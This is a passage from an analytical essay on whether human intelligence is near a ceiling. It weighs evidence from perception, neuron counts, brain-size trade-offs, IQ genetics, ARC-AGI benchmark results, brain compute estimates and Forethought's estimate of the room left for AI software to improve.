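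People also make errors when they combine senses. In one experiment that Rahnev and Denison describe, people located objects by sight and sound, and treated sight as more reliable than it was. In another, they judged texture by sight and touch, and gave sight too little weight. Rahnev and Denison warn that researchers may under-report such failures because they usually expect an optimal result. People can lose more information when the choice is harder. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among several options, and concludes that most of the sensory information never reached the decision.

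Summerfield and Li (2018) replied that distortions in perception may help a biological system code and compute efficiently. If so, the brain could use its limited resources well and still give worse answers than a system with more resources. Rahnev and Denison would rather drop the word "optimal" and explain what people actually do.

The evidence is even less favourable for deliberate reasoning. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) contrasts the near-optimal results common in perception with the errors psychologists find in more abstract judgements. For example, when people guess a stranger's occupation from a short description, they ignore how common each occupation is. General intelligence depends more on judgements like these than on estimating the height of a bar. Perception, which is much older than abstract thought, could be near its limit while reasoning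 is not.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel counts the neurons in a brain by breaking it down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. This method gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, about as many as expected for a typical primate brain of its size. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) therefore calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

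Primates have an advantage over many other mammals because they can add neurons without making each one much bigger. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, a tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain 10 or 11 times as large, but a rodent brain 35 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours, 1.5 kilograms, would have only 12 billion neurons. It would need a brain of roughly 30 kilograms to have our 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, and suggests that people may be more intelligent simply because they have more.

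Some whales may have more cortical neurons than humans. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) reports an average of 37.2 billion in ten pilot whales, almost twice the human number. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) disputes such counts, which extrapolate from thin slices of tissue, and predicts only about 3 billion for a pilot whale. If the higher figure is right, neuron count alone cannot explain human abilities. It is also a poor guide to differences in ability between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites three studies in which the cortical count varied by 100 per cent or more among individuals, yet a 2015 meta-analysis led by Jakob Pietschnig found that brain volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ.

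If Herculano-Houzel is right about primates, their ancestors may have had a good general learning algorithm that needed only more neurons to produce human thought. Or the human brain may have stopped growing because the disadvantages of a larger one outweighed the benefits, well before it reached any limit on intelligence. Both could be true, but neither supports the plateau argument much. If extra neurons turned something like an ape's mind into a human one, the human level of intelligence only reflects the size at which the brain stopped growing. The algorithm may still be excellent, but primate evolution would then be evidence against the third premise, that more hardware does not make a mind more capable.

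*Evolution of the human brain* makes the strongest biological case that human intelligence is near a limit. Hofman calculates that a primate brain would reach its maximum processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of the human brain today, because larger brains need disproportionately more wiring. He puts modern humans at about two-thirds of that maximum processing power. He also cites a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues in which the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible performance.

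These gaps are small, but they come from models of brain anatomy and signalling, and nobody has measured how intelligent such a brain would be. Hofman's peak is the brain size at which the parts outside the cortex would reach their greatest volume, which is only an indirect sign of processing power. Small multiples may matter a great deal, since a chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person. Hofman limits his conclusion to brains that keep the existing body plan, so it does not apply to a machine with faster wires or a different layout.

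### Why the brain stopped growing

From the size of fossil skulls, Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion neurons, and that Neanderthals and the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the range of people today. The number of neurons has therefore not risen noticeably for several hundred thousand years.

Food is one likely reason. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516. That is 360 more than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain needed, and Herculano-Houzel doubts great apes could get the extra energy from their diet. She thinks cooking helped solve the problem, because cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) objects that her model relies on the feeding habits of primates that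 eat mostly plants and leaves out the meat and fat in early human diets.

Hofman argues that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. This conflicts less with Herculano-Houzel's view than it seems to, because he asks whether a body could supply and cool a larger brain, while she asks whether an animal could find the food for it.

Larger brains also make childbirth harder, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis adapted for walking upright. Hofman doubts that this limits brain size, since the adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in how it develops before birth. But a brain that grows for longer after birth needs a longer childhood, and parents who feed a child for many years have fewer resources for the next one. Hofman concludes that selection for larger brains reduced growth and reproduction.

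Other animals face similar trade-offs. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that female pipefish with larger brains store less fat around their organs. Biologists struggle to establish which drawback of a larger brain matters most, because many traits vary together. But *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* points out that brain size has not evolved in only one direction, as it would have if the benefits of greater intelligence always outweighed its drawbacks.

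A gene that made people better at mathematics but left them with 2 per cent fewer surviving children would have become rarer. Yet the drawbacks that outweighed such benefits are often trivial now. A brain with 10 per cent more neurons would need about 52 extra kilocalories a day, which is the energy in half a banana, or 2.5 watts of continuous power. Evolution may have found a good compromise for an animal that has to find food, give birth and raise children. A machine does none of these things, so its best design could be very different.

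### Genes and the range of human intelligence

Genetic differences in intelligence between people offer another test. If evolution had already perfected the human design, most of these differences would come from harmful mutations, and a person without any such mutations would be as intelligent as a human could be. Otherwise, some people would carry improvements that haven't yet spread to everyone.

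*Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links to intelligence* (Savage et al., 2018) compared people's DNA with their scores on cognitive tests and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence. Nearly all the effects were tiny, and together the variants predicted about 5 per cent of the differences in scores within new groups of people. This suggests that thousands of variants affect intelligence and that researchers have yet to identify most of them.

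Rare harmful variants also contribute to differences in intelligence. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen et al., 2023) examined almost 486,000 people and found eight genes in which rare variants had large effects on cognitive function. People with more damaging variants in important genes tended to score lower.

Katja Grace, who studies the history and future of AI, thinks harmful mutations could explain why people differ so much in intelligence. The writer Scott Alexander discusses her argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. "You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece," Grace writes, but that does not mean anyone can easily make it better. If she is right, wide differences between people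 don't show that evolution missed easy improvements.

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-screening company, drew a much bolder conclusion from the large number of variants. He calculated that a person with the better version of every one could be about 100 standard deviations above average, where one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. The reasoning is the same as for coin tosses. If you toss 10,000 fair coins, you get 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average.

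The answer depends heavily on how common the better versions already are. If there are n variants with equal effects, and a person has a chance q of carrying the better version of each, then someone with all of them is √(n × (1 − q) ÷ q) standard deviations above average. For 10,000 variants, this gives:

| Chance of having each better version | Worse versions in an average person | Gain from replacing them all | Gain in IQ points |
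|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 standard deviations | 1,500 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 33 | 500 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 150 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.2 | 47 |

Hsu's figure matches the top row, where better and worse versions are equally common. If most variation consists of rare damage, as Grace suggests, the lower rows are more accurate. In the last row, a person with no harmful variants would have an IQ of about 147, which some people already exceed. That would fit with the human design being near its best. Genetic studies have found both common variants and rare harmful ones, so the real figure probably falls between the extremes, but nobody knows where.

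There are also good reasons not to extrapolate so far. The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of how many others a person has, and researchers have tested this only within the normal human range. Variants that help separately might interfere with one another or harm health in large numbers. Some may be linked to test scores only because they are more common in families that give their children a better start. IQ also ranks people against one another, so it loses its meaning at such extremes. The highest scorer among eight billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, so nobody can say what 100 standard deviations would involve.

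Selective breeding can move a trait far beyond its original range. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders more than quadrupled the weight of an eight-week-old meat chicken, though the heavier birds are prone to leg and heart problems. Even a tenth of the gain Hsu estimates would produce someone well above the highest intelligence expected in the world's population, with a brain of the same basic design. Such a gain is uncertain, but the genetic evidence doesn't rule it out.

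### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks that human variation occupies a very small part of the possible range of intelligence. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he imagines a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a "village idiot" and Einstein, then continues far to the right. He puts the two people almost next to each other because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments. He recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram and objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

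Yudkowsky adds that people evolved to hunt and to argue over shares of the meat, so it is remarkable that anyone can do physics at all. He compares Einstein's achievement to building "the fastest car ever to be made entirely out of Jello". This is a good reason to doubt that brains are ideal for science, but he assumes, without measuring, how far his line of intelligence extends beyond Einstein.

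Grace's research seems to support Hofstadter. She found that chess programs took around fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If people occupied only a tiny part of the scale, steadily improving programs should have passed through it quickly.

One explanation Alexander considers is that a brain may have enormous power that it cannot easily apply to a new task like chess. He imagines a girl whose expensive computer will run only Minecraft, so she builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. Bad chess players might similarly be using a tiny part of their brain's power, while experts have learned to use more of it. But this does not explain why people also differ widely at driving, which relies on abilities that brains evolved for. Another explanation is that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so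 their average falls within the human range. Alexander doubts that this would happen so often by chance.

He finds it hardest to dismiss the explanation that people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among people are vast. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee brain, which is 500 cubic centimetres.

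Yudkowsky is measuring differences in design, and Grace is measuring differences in performance, so both could be right. An ordinary person's brain might differ from Einstein's by only a few adjustments that still make a huge difference to what each can discover. That would count against the plateau argument, since a few more adjustments might make another huge difference. Alexander similarly argues that if evolution got from apes to humans in only a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. But those few million years may also have produced most of the available gains, and the comparison with apes cannot rule that out.

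### Bottlenecks in human thought

Some limits on human thinking seem unrelated to any general limit on intelligence. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English text is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its 43 quintillion possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so they take in about 12 bits a second.

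By comparison, *Why a Bigger Brain?* estimates that the eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that the difference may come from the earliest nervous systems, which guided animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can follow only one path at a time, and human thought may still work like a search along a single path. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, the limit comes from how nervous systems evolved to guide movement, and we can infer little from it about how fast a mind could work.

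This rate limits how much a person can deliberately learn or communicate. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would absorb about 2 gigabytes in 80 years, which would fit on a memory stick. The figure does not measure how much work the brain does, however. A chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, even after an hour of thought. The figure also leaves out much of what the body does automatically, such as keeping its balance.

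Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind and use at once, is another tight limit. The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in 2001 that it holds only about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. Towell uses the figure of seven, which goes back to older experiments in which people could do both. This limit is one reason most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though, as Yudkowsky points out, they have trillions of synapses.

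A small working memory may help people by making them group details into useful concepts, or by stopping similar memories from interfering with one another. If so, simply enlarging it might not help much. But evolution could enlarge working memory only through changes that also suited the rest of the animal, while engineers can give an AI a larger one, test it and keep it if the results improve.

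## How efficiently people and machines learn

People need far less data than AI to learn a language. A five-year-old speaks fluently after hearing perhaps 10 to 35 million words, while a large language model is trained on trillions. People who expect AI to level off see this gap as a sign that the brain is close to the best possible learner, while their opponents see it as a sign that AI has enormous room to improve. The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in data or computation.

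### Words heard and words read

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, depending on the family, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Reading a 100,000-word book every week from age 10 to 20 would add another 52 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 11 trillion words. That is about 100,000 times what the 13-year-old has heard, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 84,000 years to read that much.

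This comparison is unfair because the model also learns chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages. A fairer test gives a model only as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. One of its tests shows a model two sentences, such as "The keys to the door are missing" and "The keys to the door is missing", and checks whether it rates the grammatical one as more likely. The winning model in 2023 was right about 85 per cent of the time. Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored about 84 per cent, and individual people score about 89 per cent.

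Most of those trillions of words were therefore unnecessary for learning grammar. On tests that also required understanding what a passage meant, the small model scored about 78 per cent, compared with 84 for Llama 2. Its makers also ran it over the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The extra computation partly made up for the lack of data, so a learner that needs little data can still use a lot of computation.

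The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If an eye sends the brain 10 million bits a second, that comes to about 70 terabytes, slightly more than the roughly 60 terabytes of text used to train Llama 3. But much of this is repetition, because each moment looks much like the last. Extra bits can also add no useful information, as when a photograph of a page of computer code takes up far more bits than the code itself but shows nothing more about the program. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to earn a university degree, so people can evidently learn a great deal without most of this data.

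### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's ARC puzzles give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks. People average about 85 per cent on the original coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about 60 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher the fewer actions they need.

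ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, giving them one attempt at each game they saw. The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 games with published results, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All 10 people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

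In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
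| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

A score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means that the model completed every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it planned to make next.

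The result depends heavily on the software around the model. Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent when it could carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it wrote down. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives similar figures for newer models. With only written notes, GPT-6.2 Astra drops to 70.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent. Letting a model keep its reasoning arguably makes for a fairer comparison with people, because they remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

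Astra also cost far more than the volunteers. The run in which it scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 and covered at most 110 games, or at least $170 per game. The foundation paid its volunteers about $13 per attempted game, and estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a cheaper system that scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. Such a card draws up to 600 watts, so it would have used about a dollar's worth of electricity.

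Frieder's system tried a few actions at a time in the test games, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any useful scripts in files it could read later. It did this without adjusting the underlying model to fit the games. The best models now learn this way, after training, with less experience than an ordinary person needs, at least in small games with fixed rules. During training, however, they need far more data than people do.

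Astra's result is some evidence against the second premise of the plateau argument. If a machine can master these games in half the actions the median person needs, the median person is not close to the fewest possible. But Astra had already been trained on trillions of words, and its training may have included similar puzzles. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against a learner, so Astra could use fewer actions than a person and still be less intelligent by his definition.

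Some researchers remove that advantage by training small models on almost nothing except the puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a model that learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, about half the average human score, and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. The two models were tested on different sets of puzzles, and the second may have trained on many more examples, so the difference between their scores is not a precise measure of progress. Both results suggest that a machine can learn much of what the puzzles require without first training on text from the internet.

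### Whether evolution trained the brain first

People also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of adaptation to a world of solid objects, other animals and, more recently, speech. On this view, a language model's training corresponds to evolution, and what the model learns during a game corresponds to what a person learns in life. The gap of five orders of magnitude would then arise because the comparison counts the model's training but leaves out human evolution.

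But evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome holds 6 billion bits, 2 for each letter, or 750 megabytes. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing about 5 bits, holds 500 trillion bits. Even if the genome only described the brain's connections, it would have one bit for every 80,000 that the adult brain stores. The largest Llama 3 model is more than 1,000 times the size of the genome. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ by about 35 million single letters, or 9 megabytes.

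At one bit per character of English, the genome's 6 billion bits could replace roughly a billion words of text. Adding those to the 100 million words that a child hears gives 1.1 billion. Llama 3 was trained on 10,000 times as many, so the genome's size accounts for only about one of the five orders of magnitude between the child and the model.

A weakness of this sum is that the number of bits can be a poor measure of their importance. The rule that determines when a synapse strengthens might take only a few thousand bits to describe, but may have taken an enormous number of lives to evolve. Innate skills can also take few bits to encode. Neuroscientists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory compressed a trained image-recognition network by a factor of several hundred, to imitate the limited size of a genome, and found that the expanded copy still worked well before any further learning. A newborn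 horse can walk within hours, so it must have inherited something similar.

Inherited knowledge is a weaker explanation for language, which is between 50,000 and 2 million years old. That left evolution little time to encode much of it in the genome. People also learn algebra and programming, which are far more recent. Much of what they inherit is more probably a good general way of learning. In that respect, the genome is more like the short program engineers use to train a model than like the trained model.

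If so, the objection explains where the human advantage came from, but the advantage remains. Engineers could in principle write an equally good learning method into a file of less than a gigabyte, and until they do, AI has room to improve. The objection is stronger against the claim that people are near the optimum. Inherited knowledge is part of a child's starting point, so a child who learns from few words may not be extracting as much from each word as it seems.

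### The computation in an upbringing

Comparing computation is harder, because nobody can read a FLOP count off a brain. The usual starting point is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. One of his four methods is to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals between neurons:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
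- Each one receives an impulse between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ impulses a second across the brain.
- Reproducing the effect of each impulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thinks that including the brain's other signals would not change the total much. He concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

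At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting only the first 18 years would lower the total by less than half, which is far less than the uncertainty in the rate. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a human upbringing takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Cannell's guess of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ covers the upper half of that range.

For comparison, training a neural network takes about 6 FLOP per adjustable number for every token it reads. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models had 8 billion adjustable numbers and read 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as many operations as a brain performs during a human upbringing. The model could write fluent English and answer many factual questions, but it was far less capable than an educated adult at most long or difficult work, so in 2024, at least, the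 brain gained much more ability from the same number of operations.

### Forethought's sum, line by line

Forethought's estimate that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude starts from this comparison. In March 2025, Forethought supposed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives outside estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for training GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a factor of about 11,000. Multiplying by that factor again gives 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6, which Forethought rounds to 10²⁹.

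| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for GPT-6 | 10²⁹ FLOP | extrapolation from two earlier steps |
| Human upbringing | 10²⁴ FLOP | estimate from anatomy, uncertain by about two orders of magnitude either way |
| GPT-6 is about as capable as a person | – | assumption |
| Headroom up to the brain | 5 orders of magnitude | division of the first two figures |
| Headroom beyond the brain | 4 to 10 orders of magnitude | judgement |
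| Total | 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12 | addition |

Researchers have measured some of the quantities involved, such as the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, but no line in the table is itself a measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people in terms of computation. That figure comes from the same division of 10²⁹ by 10²⁴, so it isn't independent support.

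The fifth line matters most because it concerns how much more efficiently than the brain a learner could learn. It comes from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who asked various people how a learner might improve on the brain and how large they thought each gain could be. The suggestions fall into two groups.

The first group concerns what the brain learns from. Most of a person's life is poor training for difficult work. Someone who studied six hours a day, 200 days a year, for 16 years would have spent about 7 per cent of their first 30 years studying. A machine could spend all its time on well-chosen material. Davidson and Houlden thought better data might improve efficiency at least 3-fold and plausibly 300-fold.

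The brain also gets very little data for its size. Engineers make the best use of additional computation by enlarging a network and its training data at about the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, if this rule holds for brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides to match its size. A smaller brain that lived much longer could therefore learn more with the same number of operations. Evolution could not favor that design, because an animal has to cope with the world after a few years of experience.

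The second group of arguments concerns the learning algorithm. An image-recognition network can learn to detect an edge once and apply the same connection strengths everywhere in a picture. A brain has no known way to copy strengths from one set of synapses to another, so each part of the visual system has to learn edge detection separately. People also have to share what they know through speech, whereas machines could transfer it directly. Forethought adds that evolution searched blindly and that people vary widely in ability, though the variation could come largely from harmful mutations.

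Only the second group contradicts the claim that the brain's learning algorithm is near its best. Someone could accept that claim and still expect gains of several orders of magnitude from better lessons and longer training. Chollet's optimality bound doesn't rule out such gains either, because it applies to experience, not FLOP.

The individual mechanisms are believable, but the estimates of their size are very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden first arrived at a range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, then lowered the top to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. One reader added up their separate figures and got a top of 14. Another asked why better data should help by a factor of 300 at most, and not 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed for. The lower end is no firmer, because it is also a sum of guesses. Someone who thinks the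 brain is nearly optimal could set it at zero without contradicting any measurement.

Forethought's hardware figures do not depend on the brain. Besides the 6 orders of magnitude available from more energy-efficient chips, running more chips could add about 5. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so their share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000, for a combined factor of about 300,000. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude. With software included, the total is 23 orders of magnitude using energy on Earth and 32 using the whole sun. Without any gain from software, 11 would remain on Earth, but according to the plateau argument's third premise, such additions would not make a mind more capable.

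### The same sum with late-2026 figures

The first figure in Forethought's calculation, a supposed 10²⁹ FLOP of training compute, now looks too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than a thousandth of Forethought's figure. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A commenter replied to that post that, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the very largest may have used more.

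Replacing 10²⁹ with 10²⁶ and leaving everything else alone gives a smaller total:

| | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP or less |
| Human upbringing | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Headroom up to the brain | 5 orders of magnitude | 2 or less |
| Headroom beyond the brain | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Total | 9 to 15 | 6 to 12 |

The midpoint falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 9. At sixfold a year, the pace used earlier for algorithmic progress, a self-improving AI would use up 9 orders of magnitude in under 12 years, compared with about 15 years for the original 12 orders of magnitude.

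The gap of two orders of magnitude is as large as the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP a second, an upbringing takes 10²² FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. If it does 10¹⁷, an upbringing takes 10²⁶ FLOP and there is no gap. In that case, any model that matched a person after training with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would be the more efficient learner by this measure, and the brain could not be at the limit of learning efficiency.

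The comparison also assumes that the models are about as capable as a person. Claude Fable 5.2 outperforms most people on difficult written exams, and such models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect scores in less than ten months. But an average over many abilities can hide serious weaknesses. If matching people at everything they do would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, the gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of two.

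The revision helps the plateau argument in one way, because less of the predicted growth now comes from catching up with the brain, which is known to be possible. At least two-thirds of the estimated room for improvement is now beyond the brain's learning efficiency. That part of the estimate is based on judgement, and if the plateau argument is right, little or no such improvement is possible.

### Room below the brain and room above it

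Let M be the efficiency of today's machines, B the efficiency of the brain and C the highest efficiency possible, all measured as skill per FLOP. The total headroom in orders of magnitude is then

log₁₀(C/M) = log₁₀(B/M) + log₁₀(C/B)

The first term on the right is the distance from the machine to the brain. If a person can learn something with a hundredth of the computation the machine uses, a method at least 100 times as efficient exists, so the machine's designers have room to improve. The second term is the distance from the brain to the ceiling. Comparing machines with brains gives no information about that distance, because C does not appear in B/M.

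Where people learn a task from less data than machines need, machines could become at least as efficient as people. This gap doesn't show whether human learning is close to the best possible or far below it, and a larger gap wouldn't show that either.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI would have a long way to go if machines needed 100,000 times more text than people. But that gap would be no reason to expect the ceiling to be far above people, because it would be just as likely whether the brain was at the ceiling or a million times below it. For the same reason, a child's quick grasp of language doesn't prove that the brain is nearly optimal. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for a much higher ceiling on the brain's biological handicaps.

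No machine has yet learned more than people do from the same starting knowledge and the same 100 million words, and no model has matched people across the board after training on well under 10²² FLOP, the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range. The first result would be evidence that a machine can use data more efficiently than the brain does, and the second that it can use computation more efficiently.

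If the brain is the ceiling and the gap is a factor of 100, algorithms that kept improving sixfold a year would close it in about two and a half years, around the middle of 2029. In practice, they would slow down before then. If progress continued at full speed well past that date, it would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling at human level, unless the brain is far more efficient than 10²⁴ FLOP implies.

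## Whether progress in learning algorithms is slowing

If today's learning algorithms were within a factor of two or three of the best possible, each year should already bring much smaller gains in efficiency than the year before. The published estimates show no such decline. But they are weaker evidence against a nearby limit than they seem, because much of the past gain came from a few changes that help only in large training runs.

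### Measuring algorithmic progress

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 25 per cent, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69, and at 100 per cent it would be zero. The model's loss on a test text is its average loss per token, which some researchers call log-perplexity.

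*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. A small Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach the same loss. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more computation to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. A better algorithm can therefore bring a larger gain to someone with more computation available.

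### Estimates from 2012 to 2025

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from models built between 2012 and 2023. In the formula, loss depends on the size of the network, the amount of training data and the year, which accounts for improvements that size and data can't explain. The team found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year. Over the whole period, better algorithms increased effective compute about 22,000-fold, while the raw computation in training runs grew about ten-million-fold. A critic whom Gundlach and colleagues cite thinks the true gain from algorithms may be ten times smaller, because the models with better algorithms also tended to have more computation.

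Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find out which discoveries produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains from one set of changes gave an expected gain of 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only 7.9-fold.

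At the scale of 2023, which they put at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they could account for a gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between network size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. In 2020 Kaplan and others had recommended spending most extra computation on larger networks, but in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the data should grow just as fast. All other changes together contributed 2.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain.

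Their largest networks had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. A small error in the estimate of how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change it a lot. The experiments are better evidence that the big gains depend on scale than they are for the exact size of those gains.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better models from that of better data. They took a published model recipe and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. A 3.7-fold gain over six years is only about 24 per cent a year.

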